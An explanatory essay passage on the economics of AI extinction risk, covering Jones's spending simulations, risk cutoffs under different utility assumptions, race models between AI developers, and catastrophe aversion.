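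Because the inputs are unknown, Jones ran 10 million simulations. They varied the initial risk of extinction from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could eliminate from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending to reduce the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%.

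The 8% average is less reliable than the result that some spending is usually worthwhile, because it depends on ranges that Jones chose and there is no evidence on how much extinction risk a dollar removes. In slides from February 2026, Jones asks for much less, saying it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of American GDP, about $100 billion.

If cheap measures could halve a 4% risk, the figure to compare with the cutoff is 2%.

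### Whose cutoff counts

The calculations so far assume that one planner chooses for everyone. In reality a few developers may make the choice, and Jones suspects they may be less risk-averse than most people. If developers have log utility and everyone else has a γ of 2, the developers would accept a risk of up to 36% in exchange for 10% growth, while the public would accept at most 4.9%. Several of the experts above expect a risk of roughly 10%, which the developers would accept and the public would refuse.

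Being rich should make developers more careful. Someone with ten times the average consumption has a cutoff of 30% with log utility and only 0.5% with γ at 2. Rich founders who go ahead may think the risk is smaller than critics do, hope for longer lives, have preferences close to log utility, or expect an exceptional share of the gains. With log utility, a founder ten times as rich as average who would become 100 times richer on the day of adoption has a cutoff of 48%.

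At the other extreme, a person who would get no extra income and no extra years has a cutoff of zero, but bears the same risk of death as the founder. Sharing the gains would raise that cutoff, but only to a limit. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of no more than 7.1%, so no amount of money would make a 10% risk acceptable to that person.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the developer may gain more than society if the technology is good or suffer less if it is bad. Either mismatch makes the developer scale up faster than society would like.

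### Races

Competition can make developers ignore the cutoff altogether. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, either firms or countries, that could each deploy a very powerful AI first. The winner takes a prize worth V with probability π, the chance that the AI is safe, after paying a development cost, I. If the AI is unsafe, each rival suffers a loss of D, whoever deployed it. When the loser gets nothing from a safe AI, the two payoffs are

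leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: −(1 − π) × D

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares them. Each rival wants to deploy first whenever π × V is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose π is 90%, I is 1 and D is 100. A rival in the race deploys as soon as the prize exceeds 1.1. If the alternative were a world in which nobody deploys, it would wait for a prize above 12.2, and a planner who counts both rivals' losses would wait for one above 23.3. Doubling D to 200 raises the last two thresholds to 23.3 and 45.6 but leaves the first at 1.1. Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

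The same thing happens in the one-shot gamble. A firm that expects its rival to adopt AI anyway compares (1 − δ) × the value of winning with (1 − δ) × the value of losing. The chance of survival, 1 − δ, cancels, so the firm adopts at any risk short of certain extinction.

A firm's belief that it is more careful than its rival makes matters worse. If it thinks its own AI has a 95% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 90% chance, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by 5% of D, so a larger disaster gives it a stronger reason to hurry. Jones describes laboratories reasoning this way and calls it "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026).

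Tan's result depends on the assumption that one rival will deploy even if the other holds back. If both could hold back, neither would suffer D, and a larger D would give both a stronger reason to agree. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found this for rivals who choose before the race begins. In their model, cooperation is stable once the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models differ on whether the race has already gone too far for rivals to trust each other. In a middle case, one firm's restraint lowers the risk without removing it. Suppose a firm faces a 10% risk if it races, and its future is worth 341.7 if it wins and 330 if it loses. It should hold back only if doing so cuts the risk below 6.8%.

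Tan proposes making developers liable for damages or making the winner share the prize. Liability would have to deter developers in advance, since nobody could sue after an extinction. Jones suggests considering a tax on the chips that run AI, with the revenue going to safety research, because laboratories "do not internalize the risks to all of us".

### One shared disaster or many separate deaths

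The planner considers a 10% chance that everyone dies exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. The argument for this is that if a lottery decided which 10% would die, each person would face a 10% chance of death, the same as under the gamble. People who care only about their own survival would be indifferent between the two, and a planner who preferred one would be overruling them all. Jones relies on this reasoning when he weighs AI against disease, since a person dies either way.

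However, people care about more than their own survival. When people die separately, others can raise their children and finish their work, but extinction leaves nobody to do either. Jones's planner already counts the people who would have been born later, but not the value of a culture continuing or of parents knowing that their children will outlive them. Economists use the term "catastrophe aversion" for a preference for scattered deaths over one large disaster with the same expected death toll.

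However, people who think equal outcomes are fairer might choose the gamble. If 10% of people are certain to die, some lose everything so that the rest can prosper. Under the gamble, everyone shares the same fate, nobody is left to grieve, and there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. This argument is stronger for a group of ten people than for the whole species, because humanity would still have a future if all ten died.

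If γ is 2 and the loss from extinction is twice the planner's original figure, extinction's score falls from zero to −325. The cutoff for 10% growth is then 16.7/(341.7 + 325), or 2.5%.

| How bad extinction is, compared with Jones's planner | Growth of 10%, γ = 2 | The same, with the death rate halved | Growth of 10%, log utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth less bad | 6.0% | 34% | 42% |
| The same | 4.9% | 29% | 36% |
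| Twice as bad | 2.5% | 17% | 22% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.5% | 3.9% | 5.4% |

Catastrophe aversion lowers the cutoff, and a preference for shared fates raises it. At γ = 2, the cutoff falls by the most percentage points in the column with longer lives, because the planner there accepts a large extinction risk in exchange for fewer ordinary deaths. No study has measured how many times worse people think extinction is than the same number of separate deaths, so that multiple is a judgement. If it is ten, a planner with γ = 2 would refuse 10% growth at the 3% risk that Metaculus users assign to AI. A planner with log utility would accept it at 3%, but not at Hubinger's estimate of over 10%.
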